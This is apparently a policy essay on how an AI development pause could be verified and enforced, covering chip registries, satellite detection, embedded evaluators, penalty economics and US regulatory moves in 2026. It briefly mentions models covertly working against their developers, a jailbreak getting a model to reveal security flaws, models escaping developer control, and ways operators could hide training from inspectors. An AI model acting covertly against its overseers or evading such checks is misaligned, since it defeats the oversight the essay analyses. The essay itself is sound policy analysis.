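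Officials met the signatories on 3 December to agree on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will implement the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

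The accord sets no penalty for missing these dates, and it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that missed the dates would risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure. The government can put pressure on AI companies without the accord, as it did when it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models.

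The accord improves on the original Responsible Care by including outside auditors from the start. But as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, it doesn't create a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Six auditors could therefore approve six different sets of controls, and outsiders would struggle to tell which company was the most careful.

Stronger rules may follow. The accord leaves open whether its measures might eventually become law, and a federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). For now, a signatory could meet every deadline while training new models as fast as it can.

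## Could anyone tell whether a developer was breaking a pause?

A developer might break a pause by buying chips, training a model on them, improving its algorithms, using a new model internally or releasing one. Outsiders would probably notice a very large data centre, and they could hardly miss a release. They have almost no way of detecting better algorithms or internal use unless the company gives them access or an employee tells them.

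### Why most proposals start with chips

Compute is the easiest part of AI development to check because AI chips are physical, expensive and made by very few companies. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them. One company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore count new chips as they left a handful of factories. A trained model is much harder to track because it is a file of about one terabyte that anyone with access can copy.

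A chip registry would record who owns each chip and where it is, from the factory onwards. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying international agreements, and seven included a registry. A registry should work well for new chips, but some 20.2 million frontier AI chips already exist. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

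That million is a rough upper limit on how many chips somebody could be hiding, not an estimate of smuggling, because small companies probably bought many of them legally. Smuggled chips are especially hard to count because they may have no formal sales records. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that American export controls depend on knowing who uses a chip after its sale but include no technical means of finding out. A million chips would fill ten of the largest training clusters in Barnett's range, if somebody could gather, power and cool them without attracting attention.

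### Finding a large training run

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier that recognised every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It missed all four sites below that size. Smaller data centres use the same sort of cooling as hospitals and supermarkets. This is only one analysis, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that a state could hide even a site with 100,000 chips, although this would be difficult.

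Inspectors who find a data centre still have to work out what it is doing. A big training run draws a lot of power for a long time, but so does a climate simulation. Ansari reports that software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. The operators were cooperating, however, and nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who wants to fool it.

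Governments currently rely on what developers tell them. The EU places extra duties on developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train. A 2023 US executive order required reports on large training runs until the government revoked it in January 2025. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

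Inspectors could visit data centres to check whether a developer was breaking a pause. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat part of a declared training run to check that the result matches. If they still had doubts, the operator could switch the chips off and let the inspectors confirm it. This is reliable, but it also stops the chips from doing permitted work.

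### Better algorithms make a fixed limit weaker

A limit on training compute gets weaker as developers learn to get the same capabilities from less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year, while Barnett gives a range of three- to sixtyfold.

A hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 290 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The largest runs have probably already passed that size. If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, then *t* years later the same site could train an equally capable model in 290/*g*^*t* days.

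| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 145 days | 72 days |
| 6 times | 48 days | 8 days |
| 60 times | 5 days | 2 hours |

Real progress is less regular than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The gains were also far smaller for small models than for large ones. Regulators therefore can't assume that lowering the limit on a fixed schedule will keep up with progress. Each time they lower it, the rules also cover smaller clusters, which are the ones satellites miss.

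A pause could also restrict the research itself, and Barnett thinks some restriction would be necessary for any pause longer than a few months. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. But a state might refuse to let foreigners into classified programmes, and interviews would reveal much less if AI systems did most of the research.

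### Internal use and release

Internal use of a model is harder to detect than training because a model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. From outside, a company using a forbidden model for research looks much like a company using a permitted one. A developer also could not easily prove that it had deleted a model, since another copy might exist. Barnett therefore thinks stopping the training of dangerous models is much easier than controlling them afterwards.

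A ban on all new releases would be simple to check, because customers have to know about a product to use it. A ban on releasing models above some level of capability would be harder to check, because somebody has to measure it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often reveal little about behaviour outside the test setting.

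### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic defends his comparison with bank supervisors by arguing that a large bank knows its own risks better than outsiders do, but admits that the comparison is imperfect.

Bank supervisors work for the government and can send formal letters telling a bank to fix a problem urgently, whereas an AI company chooses its evaluators and negotiates what they may see. But government backing doesn't guarantee good supervision. According to Reuters' *US regulators cancel bank exams as Trump rollback gathers pace* (2025), many experts partly blame supervisors for the collapse of three American lenders in 2023. Regulators tightened supervision afterwards, then loosened it again under President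 Trump.

The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI differ a lot, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi).

| Evaluator | What it may examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
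| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, over four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI can redact confidential information but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
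| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

A fourth organisation at OpenAI, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to what a pause would need, because it can report on the company's practices. Mowshowitz points out that none of the assessments at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator could fulfill its agreement with OpenAI without learning about a forbidden training run elsewhere in the company.

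Apollo might not hear about a breach in conversation either. Boise State Public Radio reports that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with employees the company hasn't approved in advance, and that Apollo's evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish what approved employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

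The companies have secrets worth protecting. An evaluator may work for several competitors, and a leak could speed up the work of whoever received it. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers accessed nothing sensitive. But a source told Reuters that the information a company considers a trade secret is often the evidence an evaluator needs.

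### What METR found at Anthropic, and what it couldn't publish

METR's November 2026 assessment is the best example so far of what access can reveal. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the assessment was separate from the embedded evaluator programme, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

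Three of the models had finished training between July and October without being released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these internal models ruled out the possibility that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The public models alone left that possibility open.

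METR was also confident that the speed-up hadn't come from faster growth in training compute. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it considered that figure very uncertain. So an inspector who had only counted Anthropic's chips would have missed the speed-up. Chip monitoring can help enforce a ban on large training runs, but not a limit on how fast AI improves.

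METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks to further progress. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that the details would show other developers how to go faster.

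His argument is reasonable, but it applies to almost any evidence that a developer has found a way to speed up. The developer could still show the full evidence to a government without publishing it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it.

METR can criticise a company that invites its review. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Imprecise measurement is a bigger problem for a pacing agreement. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true rate of progress was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. If an agreement had capped progress at 1.5 times the earlier rate, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was complying.

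### Employees who speak up

Employees may know about a violation that no inspector has found. Suppose 200 people know about a secret training run, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 98%. If AI does most of the work and only 20 people know, that chance falls to 33%. A reward that doubled each person's chance of reporting would raise the 33% to 56%.

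Employees are less likely to reveal that a developer is breaking a pause if they are afraid to speak. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, other employees have seen that talking to an evaluator can be risky.

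Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include whistleblower protection. For a pause, that protection would have to cover employees who talk to evaluators as well as those who go to a regulator, and override confidentiality agreements that forbid such disclosures. A reward could compensate people for the career they might lose by reporting a violation. It would also attract some mistaken or dishonest reports, so an inspector would need to confirm a tip before anyone acted on it.

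### Which parts exist today

The eight proposals have much in common. Seven include on-site inspections, for example. But only four specify a limit on training compute, and those limits differ by a factor of a thousand. The strictest proposal, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. The largest runs have probably already passed about 100 times that. It would also monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, hundreds of times smaller than satellites can reliably find, so finding existing chips would depend on declarations, sales records and informants. The two loosest proposals would allow training runs of up to 10^27 operations with a licence.

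*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 ways to check compliance and groups them into six layers, each with a mechanism for every part of verification. With several independent layers, inspectors wouldn't have to trust any one device completely. But many of the layers still need research, and Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed.

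| Check | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Satellite searches | Work for large data centres |
| Cloud companies' usage records | Already exist, but don't cover a developer's own data centres |
| Software that recognises AI training | Works with cooperative operators |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Feasible soon |
| Embedded evaluators | At work in two companies, with their consent |
| Meters built into AI chips | Need 18 months to four years of development, then about four more years to spread |

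A pause that began in 2027 would therefore have to rely at first on inspectors and paperwork. Ansari thinks the chips need only be tamper-evident, so that inspectors can see when someone has interfered with them. International nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard.

### False alarms and missed violations

A check can miss a violation or accuse an innocent developer. When violations are rare, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of 1,000 data centres are breaking a pause, and a test catches 95% of violators but also flags 5% of innocent sites. It will flag about 5 guilty sites and 50 innocent ones. If a second, independent test is equally accurate, about four or five guilty sites and two or three innocent ones will be flagged by both. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, and a regulator would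 need one before accusing anybody.

Both kinds of error can make an agreement fail, but an inspection that misses many violations can still give a company enough confidence to hold back. In the two-company game with a 30% risk of disaster, each company holds back if it is at least 78% confident that the other will. If A is only 70% confident in B, and an inspection that catches half of all violations finds none, A's confidence rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 82%, and A holds back. An inspection that caught only a third of violations would be just enough to bring A to 78%.

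Suppose the inspection also raises a false alarm about one honest company in ten. After an alarm, A would put the chance that B was complying at 32%, and would race. An honest B would then have no reason to hold back either, and the pause would collapse even though nobody had cheated. To prevent that, the companies could agree to a second inspection before either responds.

At a 20% risk, reassurance isn't enough, because the same companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing even if the other pauses. Inspections can then keep A in the pause only if A would lose more by getting caught than it would gain by racing.

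## What penalty would make breaking the rules a bad bet?

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), first published in 1968, sets out a general theory of when penalties deter. It assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from any other use of their time and money. Offenders can have the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain or lose different amounts. Becker meant the theory to cover white-collar offences as well as robbery, so it suits companies.

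### How large a fine would have to be

Suppose a company gains *G* by breaking a pause, and the government catches and fines it with probability *p*. If the fine is *F*, cheating is a bad bet when:

*p* × *F* > *G*

If a developer would gain $10 billion by breaking the rules and has a 20% chance of being punished, the fine has to exceed $50 billion to make the violation a bad bet. That 20% is the chance of paying the fine, which is lower than the chance of being caught. If inspectors find half of all violations and the government wins 40% of its cases, the chance of paying is 20%.

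The company in this example keeps its gain even when it pays the fine. If the government also took the gain away, for instance by making the company delete the model and hand over its earnings, the fine could be $10 billion smaller.

| Chance of punishment | Fine needed if the company keeps its gain | Fine needed if it loses its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 billion | $90 billion |
| 20% | $50 billion | $40 billion |
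| 50% | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 80% | $12.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The government could recover only part of the gain, because the company's researchers would remember what they learned from the forbidden model.

In theory, a government could save money on inspectors by raising the fine, since a 1% chance of a $1 trillion fine has the same expected cost as a 20% chance of a $50 billion one. But no AI company could pay $1 trillion, and Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment.

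### What developers risk under today's laws

The fines in existing AI laws are far below these amounts.

| Law | Maximum fine | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for developers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 for fines |

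The two state laws mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. None of the three laws requires a pause, so their fines show only what legislators have been willing to threaten.

For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion. If the chance of punishment were 20%, that fine would deter only violations worth less than $300 million, and a single $1 million fine would deter only those worth less than $200,000. The European maximum at least rises with revenue, but a start-up with little revenue would risk no more than €15 million.

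The Great American AI Act, a draft federal law from June 2026, would go further than the states, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Even if the government were certain to catch a company that broke the rules, daily fines at the maximum rate would take about 27 years to cancel out a gain of $10 billion.

### Why no company can pay for a catastrophe

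Legislators could raise the fines, but a company can't lose more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that costs other people $100,000 as though it cost $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and spend too little on making it safe.

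The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is building a system with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer can lose only $500 billion, so it counts the risk as $5 billion. A safety measure that costs $3 billion would halve the risk. That would save the public $50 billion in expected damage, but whether the developer pays for it depends on the liability rule:

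- Under strict liability, a company pays for any damage it causes, however careful it was. The measure reduces the developer's expected loss by only $2.5 billion, so it isn't worth $3 billion.
- Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts consider the measure reasonable care, it frees the developer from the whole $5 billion, so the developer takes it.

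Shavell showed that negligence rules generally give companies with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does. But a developer that has taken the required safety measure owes nothing for the remaining risk, which still amounts to $50 billion in expected damage. A pause requires developers to delay building the system, and a negligence rule only gives them a reason to build it more carefully.

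Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation. He doesn't think liability is enough by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees. One big advantage of liability is that a regulator doesn't need to know in advance which precautions work. It suits damage that a developer could pay for, such as a break-in at another company.

Limited assets also weaken fines for breaking a pause. If a company is worth *A*, the harshest possible fine takes *A* and the gain as well. Even that deters cheating only if:

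*p* > *G*/(*A* + *G*)

For a company worth $500 billion that could gain $10 billion by cheating, a 2% chance of losing everything would be enough to make cheating a bad bet. For a start-up worth $5 billion with the same potential gain, the chance would have to be 67%. The $500 billion company would also need to face a 67% chance if it thought that cheating would win it a market worth $1 trillion. Fines therefore work worst on newcomers with little to lose and on anyone who expects the winner to take everything.

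A catastrophe could also destroy the company, or the courts that would have heard the case. For damage on that scale, the rules have to stop a developer beforehand. Shavell's paper includes safety requirements that a company must meet before starting, but notes that they are only as good as the regulator's ability to design them.

### Penalties other than fines

**Licences** require a developer to get permission before a large training run or a release. To punish a violation, the government only has to prove that the developer had no licence, which is easier than proving that its model was dangerous. Losing a licence also costs a large company more than a small one. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose about $1 billion in sales for every week its models were off the market. In the United States, a licensing law might face a free-speech challenge. In *A First Amendment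 Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether a model's parameters count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

**Court orders** can stop a company before it causes damage. Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. The states also want the court to forbid the creation of models capable of recursive self-improvement until OpenAI can ensure that such models will be aligned with human values. Such an order would amount to a pause for one company.

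**Cutting off chips or cloud services** stops the work itself, much as the strongest sanctions in Han and colleagues' race model stopped an unsafe developer. A cloud company could cut off access within hours. A ban on chip sales takes longer to work because the developer keeps the chips it already has. Neither would do much about a model whose parameters are already public, so Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

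**Personal liability** avoids the limit on assets, because executives can go to prison even if their company is bankrupt. Shavell thought that fear of prison could restrain people who wouldn't be careful if only their money were at stake, but that imposing such punishments was costly for society. Prosecutors would also have to prove what a particular executive knew. Another option is to make other companies liable for the developer's conduct, which according to Shavell works if they have assets and can control what the developer does. A large cloud company that rents chips to a developer meets both conditions.

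**Compulsory insurance** would make a developer pay for the risk in advance through its premiums. An insurer that can see how careful the developer is can charge less for good safety work. Otherwise, insurance may make things worse, because the developer no longer has its own assets at stake. Shavell's example is a nuclear operator that skimps on staff training because its insurer can't tell how good the training is. An AI insurer would have as much trouble seeing inside the company as a pause inspector would. The insurer, like the developer, would also run out of money in a large enough catastrophe.

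### The order of June 2026

The US government has already shown that it can take a model off the market quickly. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

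The letter didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found that the model could provide information about security flaws, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other companies' public models could find them without a jailbreak.

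On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future model releases, according to a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The legal basis was weak. The department had used a confidential letter telling one company that it now needed a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is doubtful that answering a customer's question exports anything, because the customer never receives the model's parameters or code. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation. A customer sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls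 a week later. An order with doubtful legal backing can therefore work for a few weeks, but most proposed pauses are much longer.

The order also did less than a pause would. It removed two finished models from the market, but it didn't stop Anthropic from training new ones or bar the company's American staff from using the models it had.

The government was already in conflict with Anthropic when it imposed the export controls, having banned the company from the Pentagon in February. It did not impose the same controls on the other models that Anthropic said could find the flaws. It may still have had a security reason for choosing Anthropic, since Mythos was unusually good at hacking. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Altman said he didn't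 object to extensive safety tests but didn't like the government picking the customers.

Whatever the motive, Anthropic had broken no published rule, and unpredictable penalties are poor deterrents. Becker's condition assumes that a company can avoid the penalty by obeying. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of being punished if it cheats and a 5% chance of the same punishment if it obeys. Obeying then reduces the risk by only 15 percentage points, so the fine needed to deter a $10 billion gain rises from $50 billion to $67 billion.

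The rules haven't become much clearer since. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the government's "voluntary framework" for testing frontier models an emerging licensing system that is voluntary in name only. In October the government still hadn't published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) noted that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covers.

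### Who may block a model, and on what evidence?

Two days before the order, Anthropic had itself asked Congress to let the government block dangerous models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the system he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The law would also need protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

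In October, Politico obtained a bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. As CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describe it, blocking a model would work like this:

1. An independent evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department and paid by the developer, assesses the company and its models.
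2. If the evaluator finds an imminent danger, it tells the department within 72 hours.
3. The department asks a federal judge in Washington, DC to suspend the model. It can't do so itself, and neither can any other federal agency.
4. The judge may agree only if there is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

The grounds for a suspension would be limited to danger from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. They would not include automated AI research, the fourth danger on Amodei's list in June, though it worries supporters of a pause most.

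Mowshowitz (thezvi) collected the objections to the draft bill in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, complained that the department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the disaster. The judge would also have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer. Calvin thought these requirements probably made blocking a model harder than under existing law. He also read the bill as stopping states from enforcing their own suspensions, which could affect cases like the one against OpenAI.

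Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable". It gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives, but gave the government much weaker emergency powers. Bullock saw a case for weaker powers if one expected a president to abuse them against a company he disliked. He also criticised the bill for not requiring auditors to be licensed, because unlicensed auditors would compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

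Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, answered that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but he agreed that the standard of proof mustn't be so high that nobody could use it. He pointed out that a judge could also stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which Mowshowitz welcomed as a big improvement. Cimino said Anthropic had taken the damage threshold from California law and might reconsider it. Mowshowitz objected that the Hugging Face break-in would have fallen below that threshold.

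Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. A simple cost comparison supports this for short suspensions. If a three-week suspension costs a developer $3 billion in sales, and the model might cause a $1 trillion disaster in that time, suspending it is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 0.3%. A judge is unlikely to call a risk that small imminent. A mistaken suspension also does limited harm if a court reviews it within days. Longer suspensions strengthen the case for demanding better evidence, and they give a government more opportunity to punish a company it dislikes.

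A law that imposed a pause would avoid much of this dispute. If it banned training runs above a certain size, the government would have to prove only that a company had exceeded the limit. Under Anthropic's bill, the government would have to prove separately for each model that a disaster was close.

### When a weak safety rule backfires

Heavy penalties don't help if the rule is badly designed. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The developer chooses how safe to make the system, and the specialist can then make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

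In the simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety, each company gets half the revenue, and adding an amount *x* of safety costs *x*². With no regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5. The table compares this with two sets of legal minimums.

| Rule | Safety the developer provides | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
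| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Minimum of 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Requiring the specialist to meet a minimum safety level of 0.4 makes the product less safe than having no rule. The developer can spend nothing on safety, knowing that the specialist must bring the product up to 0.4 or abandon it. Without the rule, a developer that neglected safety would lose revenue, because the specialist would add only 0.25.

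Laufer and colleagues proved that some minimum safety level will backfire however the two companies split the revenue, as long as both get a share. The minimum has to apply to the specialist alone and be lower than the safety level the companies would have reached without it. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. "Weak" here means a low safety standard. The model assumes strict penalties for missing that standard, so it doesn't show that small fines backfire.

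It also leaves out rival developers and catastrophes, so it can't predict how a pause would affect a race. It does give a reason not to regulate only the companies that build products on frontier models, because the frontier developer might respond by doing less safety work.

With minimums for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without regulation. But they couldn't rely on an unenforced agreement, because once the developer has provided 0.5, the specialist earns 0.31 by stopping at 0.75 and only 0.25 by going on to 1. An expected penalty of just over 0.06 for stopping early would be enough to make the specialist go on to 1.

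## Which kind of limit rewards making models safer?

Penalties can make a developer obey a limit, but the developer may still do no safety work while it waits. How it uses that time depends largely on what would lift the limit.

| Limit | What it restricts | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pause | More capable models | A date |
| Compute cap | Chips used for research on more capable models | A decision to raise the cap |
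| Capability ceiling | Models above a set score | A decision to raise the ceiling |
| Safeguard gate | Models above a set capability that lack matching safeguards | Evidence that the safeguards are in place |

Suppose a developer expects its next model to earn $1 billion a week. Adequate safeguards would be ready in 26 weeks without extra effort, or in 16 with a $4 billion safety programme. If customers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, the programme pays only if it lets the developer start selling sooner.

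### A pause of fixed length

If a coming pause covers only training, the developer has a reason to finish the largest run it can before the deadline. Once the pause begins, the safety programme won't let the developer resume training any sooner, because the length is fixed at 26 weeks. The developer does better to spend the $4 billion on chips, data and small experiments, then start a very large training run when the pause ends.

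Opponents of a pause call these stored-up chips and ideas an overhang, and expect AI to improve in a sudden jump once developers can use them. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. If that continues, and better algorithms also double the value of each chip every year (the low end of the range in the *International AI Safety Report*), the same money would buy about 1.6 times as much effective training after a six-month pause and 128 times as much after a five-year pause. The overhang is therefore a minor objection to a short pause but a serious one to a long pause.

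Pause advocates can reply that a jump in capabilities after a pause only takes AI to a level it would have reached sooner without one. That is true unless the pause attracts extra investment. But the jump also skips the models in between, and researchers learn to control a strong model partly by finding mistakes in a slightly weaker one.

A regulator could avoid the jump by lifting the pause in stages. If training runs could double in size every three months, developers would take 21 months to use up the 128-fold overhang. A pause could also cover chips. The essay *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety* points out that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage. But chips have many other uses, so restricting them would meet more resistance than restricting training runs.

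Another objection to a pause is that safety researchers would spend it studying outdated models. Amodei considered this decisive in 2023, but by September 2026 he was calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. A fixed pause would provide that time but give developers no commercial reason to use it for alignment.

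### A cap on research compute

A compute cap limits the chips a company may use to make its models more capable. If the regulator bases each company's cap on its past use, the company has a reason to use more chips before the cap takes effect. Under the cap, it tries to get more capability out of each chip, and it keeps those more efficient methods when the cap rises.

There may be plenty of room for that. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

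The $4 billion safety programme doesn't pay under a compute cap either, because the cap is the same for safe and unsafe models. If safety research counts towards the cap, the programme also uses chips that could have gone into capability. Exempting safety research solves the second problem but gives the developer a reason to describe as much of its work as possible as safety research.

A cap does have the advantage that nobody has to judge how capable or safe a model is. A developer also loses less by obeying a cap if it can still earn money from its data centres. The think tank IFP proposes setting thresholds for automated AI research that poses severe risks. If a company passed one, policy would encourage it to move compute and staff to other work, such as running existing models for customers and building applications.

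### A ceiling on capability

On 30 November 2026, a few hours after Amodei published his second pacing essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed their own limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raise the limit over time, because they think people could lose control even of a perfectly aligned AI. They also want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the test at the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing.

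OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. A language model predicts each next token in a text by giving every possible token a probability. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it wasn't trained on, so a lower score is better. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, also known as the loss. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. The examples below come from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

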